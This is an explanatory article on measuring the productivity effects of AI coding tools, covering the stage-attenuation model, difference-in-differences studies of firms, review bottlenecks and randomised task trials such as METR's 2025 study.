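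Effects were also much smaller for people who were already very active. Among the tenth of adopters with the most releases beforehand, releases fell by 0.7%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the tenth with the most commits, commits rose by 12%. These numbers may be a better guide than the averages for a company whose developers write code full-time.

### A model of the stages

Demirer and colleagues explain attenuation with a simple model. At each stage, people combine what comes from the stage below with their own effort. A developer fits lines of code together into working files, for example, and a reviewer checks a pull request. If AI multiplies the code but the people at the later stages do no more work than before, only part of the gain gets through each stage. The formula for one stage is:

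G′ = [θG^ρ + 1 − θ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| G | The factor by which output from the stage below has grown | 3.28 for a 228% rise |
| G′ | The factor by which this stage's output grows as a result | calculated |
| θ (theta) | How strongly this stage responds to a small increase from below, with human effort unchanged | 0.75, so 1% more input gives about 0.75% more output |
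| σ (sigma) | The elasticity of substitution, or how easily more input from below can replace human effort | 0.25 |
| ρ (rho) | σ in the form that the formula needs | −3 |

If σ were zero, a stage would need its two ingredients in fixed proportions. For example, if every pull request needed an hour of review, extra pull requests would be useless without extra hours. If σ were above 1, plentiful code could largely make up for scarce review. A value of 0.25 is close to fixed proportions.

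The researchers chose θ and σ to fit the autocomplete results, because autocomplete affects only the writing of code and any gain at later stages has to come from below. They start with the 228% rise in lines, so G is 3.28. Raised to the power of −3, this is 0.028. Multiplying by 0.75 and adding 0.25 gives 0.271, and raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.54. The model therefore predicts a 54% rise in files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 1.30 for commits, and so on up to releases:

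| Stage | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched | +54% | +51% |
| Commits | +30% | +36% |
| Pull requests opened | +19% | +11% |
| Repositories touched | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +9% | +10% |

The model fits well except at pull requests. But the researchers picked two parameters to match five numbers, so a fairly good fit isn't strong evidence that the model is right.

In the model, if AI could write unlimited code at no cost, G^ρ would shrink to zero and files would rise by a factor of 0.25^(−1/3) = 1.59, or 59%. Commits would rise by 32%, pull requests by 20%, repositories by 14% and releases by about 9%, which is almost the same gain in releases as autocomplete gives. Doubling the amount of code would raise releases by 8%, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first doubling.

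A tool that helps at a later stage can increase releases more, even if its gain at that stage is smaller. In this model, directly raising the number of pull requests by 20% would add as many releases as unlimited code would.

For interactive agents, the formula predicts that a 741% rise in lines of code will lead to 20% more pull requests and 9% more releases. The measured gains were 65% and 20%. Demirer and colleagues think the gains were larger than predicted because agents also help directly with later work, such as summarising changes for a reviewer. This is plausible, but incorrect parameters in the formula could also explain the gap.

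The 9% limit also holds only if human effort at the later stages stays fixed. In a real team, developers who spend less time coding can spend more time reviewing and testing, so the limit is an estimate of what more code can achieve if nothing else changes, not a forecast for any company.

### Whether verbose code explains the pattern

The evidence on duplication suggests that AI tools can write more lines than a task needs. If much of the 741% increase in lines is unneeded code, the real gain was smaller from the start, and a human bottleneck may not be the reason commits rose so much less than lines.

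Demirer and colleagues accept that verbosity may inflate the number of lines and files, but say it doesn't affect the number of commits, pull requests or releases. This is a good answer for the later stages, because needless comments can't explain why commits rose by 109% with interactive agents while releases rose by 20%.

They also argue that the concern doesn't apply to autocomplete, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. This is less convincing, because a developer in a hurry can easily accept a ten-line suggestion where three lines would do.

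Another possibility is that developers who use AI make smaller commits and pull requests. The researchers reply that this would raise the counts at the higher stages and so make attenuation look weaker than it is. That is true of the drop from lines to commits, but smaller commits would make the drop from commits to releases look larger than it is, because splitting the same work into twice as many commits doesn't produce more releases.

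The researchers point out that the average number of lines per commit didn't fall after adoption. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of 129,134 GitHub projects, similarly found that commits made with agents are larger than those made by people alone. But a commit can contain more lines and still do less if the code is more verbose.

Verbosity matters even more for the 9% limit. Suppose half of the lines that developers wrote with autocomplete were padding, so that useful code rose by 64% instead of 228%. With θ = 0.72 and σ = 1, the formula simplifies to G′ = G^θ and gives gains of 43%, 29%, 20%, 14% and 10%, which are nearly as close to the measured gains as the original predictions were. But when σ is 1 there is no limit, and every further doubling of useful code would raise releases by about 14%. The measured attenuation is real either way, but I wouldn't rely on the claim that unlimited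 code would add only 9%, because it depends heavily on taking the line count at face value.

### Whether the tools caused the gains

Developers in the study chose to adopt these tools, so the researchers had to check whether they would have become more productive anyway. They ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One was GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with extra features, which had no detectable long-run effect on commits. The other was Docker, which packages a program together with everything it needs to run. They detected Docker in the same way as Claude Code, from the first commit to a particular file:

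| | Autocomplete | Docker | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +183% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +23% | +109% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +22% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +12% | +20% |

Docker may make developers more productive, so the researchers treat its effect as an upper limit on the bias. Subtracting all of it still leaves an 86% increase in commits for interactive agents.

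The same subtraction for releases leaves only about 8 percentage points, and the margin of error includes zero. Autocomplete's effect on releases is slightly smaller than Docker's. Demirer and colleagues write that the non-AI tools have much smaller effects at every stage, but this holds only against agents. The study therefore gives strong evidence that agents raise coding activity, but much weaker evidence that any of these tools increases the number of releases.

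The increase also shrinks for Docker, from 183% more lines to 12% more releases, so some of the pattern may have little to do with AI. A developer who starts something new can easily add thousands of lines in a week, but the number of projects with a release can't change nearly as much.

Three other checks support a causal effect on commits. Before adoption, the output of adopters and their matches followed similar trends. The gains lasted 30 weeks, while a busy spell would probably have faded. Among the earliest Claude Code adopters, the gain rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and that rise is hard to explain by a busy spell.

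#### The year-earlier comparison

Comparing 2025 with 2024 can't separate the tool's effect from anything else that changed for developers between those years. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) avoided this problem by using a comparison group from the same period. It followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, along with 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Reviews became faster and less detailed in both groups, so agents in a repository probably weren't the cause. Coding effort stayed stable after adoption, which is very different from a 109% rise in commits.

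But developers in Awan's comparison group may have used AI without leaving a trace, which would hide some of its effect. Demirer and colleagues went back a year to avoid this problem. Their design is likely to overstate the effect, and Awan's to understate it.

*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study that used a different method and produced a much smaller estimate again. The study trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI raised developers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The estimate covers a broad population, including people who hardly use AI, so it doesn't contradict a large gain for adopters of agents. But it suggests a company should be careful about applying the adopters' gains to its whole staff.

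#### Public projects and uneven releases

The study covers only public repositories, while most companies keep their code private. According to Microsoft's internal data for November 2025, the study's method found only 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, because the rest used it entirely in private repositories. Among the users it did find, 73% of agent use was in public repositories. The study therefore describes those developers fairly well, but may not describe people who work on a company's private code.

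A company may also need approval from several departments before a release, while a public project may have one volunteer who can release at any time, so a smaller share of the extra code could reach a release at companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies companies directly and also finds that gains in coding don't fully pass through to software output.

Releases also vary widely in content, which the study doesn't measure, so the change in delivered features could be much larger or smaller than 20%. Many companies that run online services deploy changes continuously and never publish a numbered version on GitHub.

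The estimates stop in early February 2026. Claude Code's effect grew with a better model, so the figures for newer agents could be considerably higher, at least for commits.

### New apps and how many people use them

Demirer and colleagues also looked for extra software in four marketplaces, where they could count new applications directly. Three of them had clear increases or a break from an earlier decline:

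| Marketplace | New apps per month, earlier | New apps per month, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April) |
| Google Play Store | about 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 |

The fourth, SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration. The timing elsewhere broadly matches the arrival of agents, although growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents were common.

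Total use of the new apps didn't rise. For each month's new apps, the researchers added up the first three months of ratings on Apple's store, or of downloads on Google's and Chrome's. The totals for Apple and Google were about the same in 2025 as in 2024. Chrome's totals fell, but they were already falling before 2025.

A larger share of the new apps also had almost no audience. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. On the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

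The researchers can't separate two explanations, because both would produce the same figures. The additional apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to publish an app without the testing and polishing that would make people want it. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but get less attention each, because people have limited time and search rankings have limited space. Usage may also respond too slowly to show up yet, since the data cover little more than a year of agents.

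Demirer and colleagues also rule out the possibility that users gain from niche apps that suit them better, which seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Some of those apps could suit their users better than the apps they used before, even if total usage is flat.

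These results also have limited relevance to most companies. A marketplace count goes up when someone publishes a new app, but not when the accounting company adds a spreadsheet export to a product it already sells.

### Drawing the same table for one company

A company can make its own stage-by-stage table, and it can end with delivered features, which are a better final stage than GitHub releases. It needs one period from before the team adopted AI and one of equal length from after, preferably starting about 20 weeks in, once the initial experiments are over. The same teams should be in both. Here are invented figures for the accounting company:

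| Stage | Quarter before | Quarter after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | 120,000 | 300,000 | +150% |
| Commits | 1,500 | 2,700 | +80% |
| Pull requests opened | 400 | 640 | +60% |
| Pull requests merged | 360 | 468 | +30% |
| Features with all code merged | 38 | 48 | +26% |
| Features delivered | 36 | 39 | +8% |

The largest drop is between lines and commits, but it is the least informative because verbose code and different commit habits could account for all of it. The drop between opened and merged pull requests deserves more attention. The number of pull requests that the team opened but didn't merge rose from 40 to 172. Only those still waiting for review are evidence of a review bottleneck, so they should be counted separately from those that developers closed on purpose, for example because they had asked several agents to try the same task.

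Merged pull requests per completed feature hardly changed, going from 9.5 to 9.8. This suggests the team isn't just splitting its work into smaller pieces or merging many more fixes. If the ratio had doubled, the company would need to sort its pull requests before drawing conclusions from them.

There is another gap between finished code and release. In the later quarter, developers finished the code for 48 features and customers received 39. The other nine may still be behind feature flags, and a product manager who reviews the flags every week might release them sooner.

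A feature that developers finish in the last week of March may not reach customers until April. If features usually wait three weeks for release, the company can count the last row over a quarter that starts three weeks later. Otherwise the table will show this delay as attenuation, especially while output is growing.

The bottom rows need more data than the top ones. A change from 36 features to 39 could easily be chance, so the company should combine several quarters before it reports an 8% gain. It shouldn't estimate its own θ and σ from six numbers, because many pairs of values would fit those numbers about equally well.

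## Comparing companies before and after they adopt AI tools

If a company compares one quarter before it adopted AI tools with one quarter after, the difference includes the effects of everything else that changed in between. To isolate the effect of the tools, the company needs to estimate what would have happened without them, usually by looking at similar teams or companies that haven't adopted them yet.

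### What else changes in the meantime

Suppose the accounting company gave its developers agents on January 1, and it delivered 36 features in the quarter before and 45 in the quarter after, a rise of 25%. But it freezes releases every December, while its customers close their books, so some features finished in autumn always reach customers in January. If it delivered 32 and 38 features in the same two quarters a year earlier, the season alone could explain a rise of 19%.

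The company may also have hired six engineers in September who needed a few months to learn the codebase, and delivery would then speed up even without AI. Layoffs would slow it down. A reorganisation can also speed up delivery if it lets one team release without waiting for another. The AI tools change too, so if a better model comes out in February, the second quarter mixes the effects of two quite different tools.

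Customer success stories often rely on before-and-after comparisons. In a Jellyfish press release, an engineering manager at TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, says that time per issue halved and that deployments and epics resolved per month both doubled after the company began using Augment, an AI coding tool. Even if these figures are accurate, there is no way to tell how much of the change Augment caused without a comparison group.

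If everyone at a company starts using AI on the same day, it is hard to separate its effect from those of other changes afterwards. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The goal applied to all the engineers at once, so the researchers couldn't separate its direct effect from those of other company-wide changes at the time. They measured the effect of AI using the dates when individual developers started to use it.

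### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares the change among adopters with the change, over the same months, in a group that hadn't adopted yet. Here are two invented groups of companies:

| Features delivered | January to June | July to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted agents on July 1 | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Had not yet adopted | 80 | 96 | +16 |

Both groups improved, so something besides agents was probably helping. Subtracting the non-adopters' change from the adopters' change gives an estimated effect of 14 features from agents. The adopters' higher starting output doesn't affect this estimate, because the method compares only changes.

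The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without agents, the adopters would have changed by as much as the other group. That can mean by the same number of features or by the same percentage. The other group grew by 20%. If the adopters had also grown by 20%, they would have gone from 100 features to 120, and the estimated effect of agents would be 10 features instead of the 14 found by assuming the same number. An analyst should choose between the two before seeing the results.

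Analysts can't prove the assumption because they can't observe what the adopters would have done without agents. They can check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the year or two before adoption. That would reveal adopters that were already growing faster, but not a company that bought agents in the same month it hired a much better head of engineering.

When companies adopt AI tools at different times (staggered adoption), each can serve as a comparison for the others until it adopts. Companies that have already adopted make a poor comparison because their gains may still be growing. Suppose one company adopts early and releases 100, 110 and then 120 features in three successive half-years. A second releases 100 in each of the first two, then adopts and releases 110 in the third. Both gained 10 in the last half-year, so subtracting the first company's gain from the second's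 gives an estimated effect of zero, even though AI tools added 10 features at the second company.

### Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by Harvard economists Chen and Stratton, uses a staggered design. The version dated August 4, 2026 covers 718 firms that use Jellyfish, with about 700,000 workers and 300 million recorded events from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include coding activity, Jira issues and calendar meetings, so Chen and Stratton can follow work from code to finished tickets within the same firms.

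The study assumes that, without the tools, early adopters would have followed similar paths to firms that adopted late or not at all. Chen and Stratton argue that firms need security and legal approval and usually run a small pilot before buying such tools, and that the time this takes varies for reasons unrelated to growth. This is plausible, but a firm with ambitious plans for the year may push the purchase through faster, and it would have delivered more anyway. The study could also understate the effect, because developers at firms that hadn't bought agents may have used their own.

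| Change after a firm adopts | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Jira issues resolved | no significant rise | no significant rise |
| Epics resolved | no significant rise | no significant rise |

Here, "assistants" means autocomplete and chat. They have a statistically significant effect on commits, but not on lines of code or pull requests. Agents have a significant effect on all three. These effects are much smaller than the gains Demirer and colleagues found among individual adopters on GitHub, probably because Chen and Stratton count a whole firm as an adopter, including employees who hardly use the tools.

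The two output measures come fairly close to delivery. An issue counts as resolved once its code is deployed, though the code can still be behind a feature flag.

A flat ticket count could hide a real gain if each ticket now covers more work. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no evidence that the average had changed. This check matters because ticket sizes do change. *Impact of AI-Tooling on the Engineering Workspace* (Chretien and Albarran, 2024) found that tickets shrank by an average of 16% at four companies using Copilot. If total work had stayed the same, that would have raised the number of tickets by 19%, so smaller tickets can't explain a flat count.

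Comparing changes over time gives a very different answer from Arcolano's cross-sectional comparison, which also used Jellyfish data. That comparison found 56% more epics per engineer at the companies with the most AI use.

#### Why this isn't proof of zero effect

The estimated effects of agents on output were small and positive, with a margin of error that included zero. Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12%, but not one of 10%, which at the accounting company would mean about 14 extra features a year. The August results are good evidence that output rose by much less than code did, but weak evidence that it didn't rise at all.

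The 12% limit also applies to whole firms. If half of a firm's engineers used agents and the others worked as before, a 12% rise for the firm would mean a 24% rise for those who used agents.

Output per engineer could also have risen while total output stayed flat, if firms had cut staff. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. If the number of engineers had fallen by 10% while output stayed flat, output per engineer would have risen by 11%.

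Jellyfish suggested several reasons for the flat output when it publicised the first version of the study. Developers may use the time they save for testing and tidying old code. Companies may also use AI for safer work, such as fixing old bugs, instead of important new features. The second reason could explain a flat number of epics, but not a flat number of issues, because fixing a bug usually resolves an issue.

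#### The November update

Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14 with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the new results, which cover 720,542 engineers. They include a rise in output:

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data end | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
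| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Jira issues resolved | no significant rise, at most 12% | +13.7%, borderline significance |

The November estimate for resolved issues is above the August version's upper limit. The two versions could both be right, because the set of firms changed and the later months include better agents and more experienced users. But the August version is no longer good evidence that agents don't increase output. In the November version, 10% more pull requests is associated with about 4% more resolved issues. The estimate for assistants is still about zero.

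Both versions have the same limits. As Woodruff points out, all the firms pay for an engineering analytics platform, so they may be better organised than most. Both versions measure output in tickets, and AI can change how people write and close them. Even the newer data end before the current models were released, and the effect appears to be growing, so 13.7% may already be too low.

#### Positive results elsewhere

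He and colleagues found a larger rise in activity at the one company they studied, with data up to April 2026. They compared each developer's pull requests before and after the developer started using AI. To account for company-wide trends, they also made comparisons with colleagues whose AI use didn't change. Pull requests rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept rising with use to about 1.5 times the earlier level. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The added pull requests were larger and more often contained features or bug fixes, which is some evidence that developers weren't simply padding their numbers. However, pull requests were the company's official target, and the study didn't count delivered features. The company was also an unusually favourable setting because it didn't limit tokens. Even there, most of the gain was in newer code, and old repositories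 saw very little.

*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to study small firms on a Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI into the programs its sellers use. Adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%. This is weak evidence about software companies, because a small shop can probably put a better product description online the same day, waiting for far fewer people than a software team releasing a feature. It does show that company-level gains from AI can be large enough for this method to detect.

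### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and output mainly to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and asked for changes more often. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that average review time rose by 49%, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of pull requests sent back for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. A French news report, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, also gives the 49% figure and reports that the share sent back nearly doubled. Woodruff reports slightly higher November figures, 56.1% for review time and 38.6% for comments.

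Here is what the August averages would mean for a firm that used to submit 100 pull requests a month:

| | Before agents | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | 100 | 123 |
| Sent back for changes | 13 | 31 |
| Not sent back | 87 | 92 |

Of the 23 additional pull requests, 18 correspond to additional requests for changes. The number that pass review without a request for changes has risen by only 6%. This calculation is rough because it combines averages across firms. Developers also eventually merge many of the pull requests sent back for changes.

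Longer reviews delay features, but once the review queue stops growing, they don't by themselves reduce the number of features delivered each month. If submissions rise by 23% while output stays nearly flat, either the queue is still growing, more pull requests are ending without a merge, or each issue needs more pull requests. The published averages don't show which of these explanations applies, but a company can find out from its own records.

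#### Weaker drafts, more volume or stricter rules

A higher volume of pull requests would make each one wait longer, and in the November version, the wait for a reviewer rose by 59.9%. But volume doesn't explain why reviewers send back a larger share, since overloaded reviewers would more likely skim and approve. The pull requests didn't get significantly larger either, so the increase isn't simply due to each one containing more code.

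Less finished code explains these facts better. If agents submit such code, reviewers will comment more and send more of it back, even when the pull requests are the same size. Chen and Stratton's model allows for this because it lets AI change both the amount of code and its quality. Extra reviewers would still shorten the wait, so Pipeline Mag goes a little too far when it concludes from the less finished code that hiring them may be the wrong remedy. But developers who check an agent's code properly before submitting it would help with both problems.

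Stricter review rules could produce the same figures even if the code hadn't changed. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the engineer's company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project, and that person had time about once a week. A rule like that lengthens the wait for approval, and senior engineers may also ask for more changes. But this is one account from 21 interviews, and nobody knows how many firms have such rules.

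Weaker drafts are probably the main reason for the extra requests, and volume probably explains much of the extra waiting. To find its own reasons, a company can remove the dates and authors from a sample of old and new first drafts, shuffle them, and have reviewers rate them by the same written standard. If the new drafts do just as well, the rules or the reviewers have become stricter. The company should also compare the weeks before and after any change in its approval rules.

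#### How firms have responded

Firms have already moved people towards review. Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour on review rose by 43.4%. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, so new staff can't take over much of the reviewing at first. AI tools hadn't replaced these reviewers either. Pipeline Mag reports that nearly 80% of firms had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests.

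Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams approve the large volume of AI code without much scrutiny, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Bug reports per developer hadn't changed significantly, so Woodruff now regards the bottleneck as a safeguard that works under heavy load. Bug reports only partly measure whether it works, and the study has no data on outages.

Review did not slow down at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. That may be because a target for merged pull requests gives everyone a reason to approve quickly. Slow review is therefore a common but not inevitable result of adopting agents, and a company can remove the delay without improving its reviews.

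Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output in their model rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. The exact numbers deserve little weight because AI tools change every few months, but the large difference between the two scenarios is a good reason for companies to measure review time separately.

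### Introducing tools team by team

A company can copy this design by giving the tools to some teams before others. Suppose the accounting company's 24 engineers work in four teams. The reports and payroll teams get agents on July 1, and the invoicing and mobile teams get them six months later. Before July 1, the company decides to measure delivered features and writes down how to count them. It uses the same rules for all four teams throughout.

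| Features delivered | January to June | July to December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and payroll (agents from July) | 36 | 45 | +25% |
| Invoicing and mobile (no agents yet) | 36 | 39 | +8% |

Teams that adopted agents improved by 25%, and teams without agents improved by 8%. The estimated effect of agents is therefore about 15% (1.25 ÷ 1.08), rather than the 25% that a plain before-and-after comparison would give.

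That estimate is very uncertain. If features arrive roughly independently, these four counts are compatible with anything from a 39% loss to a 117% gain. A comparison group removes some errors but adds noise, because its counts also vary by chance. To have a good chance of detecting a true gain of 20% within the same 12 months, the company would need about 940 features in each of the four counts. At half a feature per engineer per month, that would take more than 600 engineers.

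A smaller company can add a second outcome that has more data, such as resolved tickets with a check on their size, as long as it also chooses this one in advance. It should also extend the period before the tools arrive to at least a year, to cover every season and show whether the teams' output used to rise and fall together. To test whether the teams are comparable, it can repeat the calculation as if the first teams had got agents a few months earlier than they did. If a clear "effect" appears at that false date, the teams weren't comparable.

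The keenest teams, which managers will want to start with, may already be improving faster than the others. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the early adopters were opening far more pull requests than other developers before they had any AI tools. The order in which teams get the tools should depend on something unrelated to delivery, such as when each team's software licences expire. Drawing lots is better still, because it makes the rollout a randomised trial.

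A company should date adoption from the day it gave a team access, even if the team ignored the tool for a month. Researchers who study public projects don't have such dates. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) instead uses the first month with a pull request by an agent. A project is active in any month when it has a new pull request, so this method tends to place adoption in busy periods. A company that controls its own licences can avoid this problem by using the access date.

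Teams that share reviewers should get the tools at the same time. Otherwise the first teams may fill the shared review queue with agent-written code and slow down the teams that are still waiting, which would make agents look more effective than they are. The company should also record who joins or leaves each team, and ask the waiting teams whether they use AI tools of their own.

Six months may be too short a gap between the groups. The company in He and colleagues' study came close to doubling its pull requests only in the tenth month after it set that goal, because developers' gains grew as they used the tools more. A longer gap would capture more of that growth, but half the engineers would have to wait longer for tools that may well help them. Once those engineers get the tools, the company has no comparison group left and can't separate later gains from the effects of other changes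 that year.

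## Running a randomised trial inside a company

A company that gives AI tools to some teams before others may need hundreds of engineers to detect a moderate gain in delivered features. It needs far fewer to test whether AI shortens the work on individual tasks. Tasks are randomly assigned so that each developer does some with AI and some without, and the company compares how long they take. This doesn't measure whether customers get features sooner, but it leaves much less doubt about what caused the difference in task times.

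The assignment has to be random because people who choose to use AI differ from those who don't. Third Bit cites a two-year study of GitHub Copilot at a large IT organisation, where the developers who used Copilot had been more active than the others before it arrived.

### Shore's procedure

Shore's comparison of actual times with earlier estimates is a randomised trial of this kind. Its design follows a METR trial, which *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

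The company first defines two ways of working, one with AI and one without, and lets people practise both. When companies introduce AI, they often also streamline requests and put business experts in closer contact with developers, which would speed up the work even without AI. Shore includes these improvements in both ways of working so that their effect isn't attributed to AI. The company also needs a rule for borderline tools. METR banned AI autocomplete from the tasks without AI but allowed search engines, although some of them use AI internally.

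Next, developers estimate how long each task will take. They do this before anyone knows whether they will use AI for it, because a developer who expects AI to help will give a lower estimate, which makes the task look slow by comparison. Shore expects the estimates to be too low, which does no harm if they are equally low for both groups of tasks. Writing down the task at this stage also fixes its scope, so a developer can't split it into easier ones after learning how it was assigned.

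A script then randomly assigns each task to one of two groups, AI allowed or AI not allowed, so developers can't reserve AI for the tasks that suit it best. Developers also work on both groups during the same weeks, so a release freeze or a new colleague affects both about equally, unlike in a comparison of one quarter with the next.

Developers record how long each task took when they finish it. This time should include corrections after review, because otherwise one way of working could look faster only because its first drafts are rougher. Estimates must not become deadlines, because a developer who finishes early with AI and then polishes the code until the estimated time runs out would hide the gain. Shore plots 112 tasks from the video game *Star Citizen*, whose makers published their estimates and actual times. Only two tasks finished early, while about 18 took exactly as long as estimated,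 which Shore considers a classic sign of work expanding to fill the time allowed.

Finally, the company compares each person's tasks with AI to the same person's tasks without it, and averages the differences across people. Some developers always underestimate how long tasks will take, and others spend half the day helping colleagues. If these developers happened to be assigned more of the AI tasks, pooling everyone's tasks would make AI look worse than it is.

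### Eight tasks from one developer

Here are invented results for one developer at the accounting company:

| Task | Way of working | Estimate (hours) | Actual (hours) | Actual ÷ estimate | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With AI | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.000 |
| 2 | With AI | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| 3 | With AI | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| 4 | With AI | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
| 5 | Without AI | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
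| 6 | Without AI | 5 | 12 | 2.4 | 0.875 |
| 7 | Without AI | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| 8 | Without AI | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.916 |

The right average for ratios is the geometric mean. The four ratios for tasks with AI multiply to 2.4, and the fourth root of 2.4 is about 1.24. The four for tasks without AI multiply to 10.8, whose fourth root is about 1.81. Relative to their estimates, tasks with AI therefore took 1.24 ÷ 1.81 = 0.69 times as long as tasks without it, or about 31% less time.

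Logarithms give the same answer by addition. The logarithms average 0.219 with AI and 0.595 without, a difference of −0.376, and e^−0.376 is 0.69. Averaging logarithms also gives equal weight to proportional overruns and savings. A task that takes twice its estimate and one that takes half should cancel out. Their logarithms, 0.693 and −0.693, average zero, whereas the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25.

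The choice of average matters most when a task goes badly wrong. Shore's ratios roughly follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve and the ratios have a long tail of large overruns. Suppose task 4 had taken 36 hours, or 12 times its estimate. The result would change from 30% less time with AI to about twice as much using ordinary averages, but from 31% less to 7% more using geometric means. The company still has to pay for all 36 hours, so it should report total hours next to the geometric means, especially if agents occasionally fail in expensive ways.

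#### How little eight tasks can tell

There are 70 equally likely ways to divide eight tasks into two groups of four. If AI made no difference, 18 of them would give a gap at least as large as this one in one direction or the other, so chance alone would produce such a result about one time in four. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 65% less time with AI to 34% more.

How many tasks a company needs depends on how much its ratios vary. The margin of error in METR's 2025 trial implies that a task's actual time typically missed the time its forecast suggested by a factor of about 1.85. With that much variation, and half the tasks assigned each way, these are rough numbers for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

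| True reduction in time per task | Tasks needed in total |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 |
| 30% | 95 |
| 20% | 240 |
| 10% | 1,100 |

The accounting company's 24 engineers could reach 240 tasks by doing ten each, perhaps within a month or two. The calculation assumes that tasks are independent, but AI may help some people much more than others, so ten tasks from each of 24 people are much better evidence about the company than 120 from each of two.

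### Felt and measured speed in METR's 2025 trial

Early randomised trials mostly found that AI made developers faster. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task, and those with AI features took about 21% less time. Cui and colleagues ran field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, where developers given access to Copilot's autocomplete completed about 26% more pull requests. Becker and colleagues report gains of 14 to 51% in field studies of this kind, but object that these studies relied on activity measures. Their own trial defined each task in advance and measured how long it took.

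The trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from the large open-source projects they normally worked on. The developers had an average of five years' experience with those projects, whose codebases averaged 1.1 million lines. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

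Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes but felt as if it had taken 80. Outside experts also wrongly predicted that AI would save time, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

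The developers were quite good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. Their forecasts were therefore useful for adjusting for task size, even though their beliefs about AI were wrong. The adjustment mattered because the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. Comparing average times without it would have given a slowdown of 34%.

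Line counts would have been even more misleading. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without access to AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. A company that judged the same work by lines of code would probably have concluded that AI had made these developers more productive.

The slowdown result is out of date because current agents are far more capable than the tools the developers used. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The setting was also hard for AI, since these developers knew their large codebases very well and slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warned at the time against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

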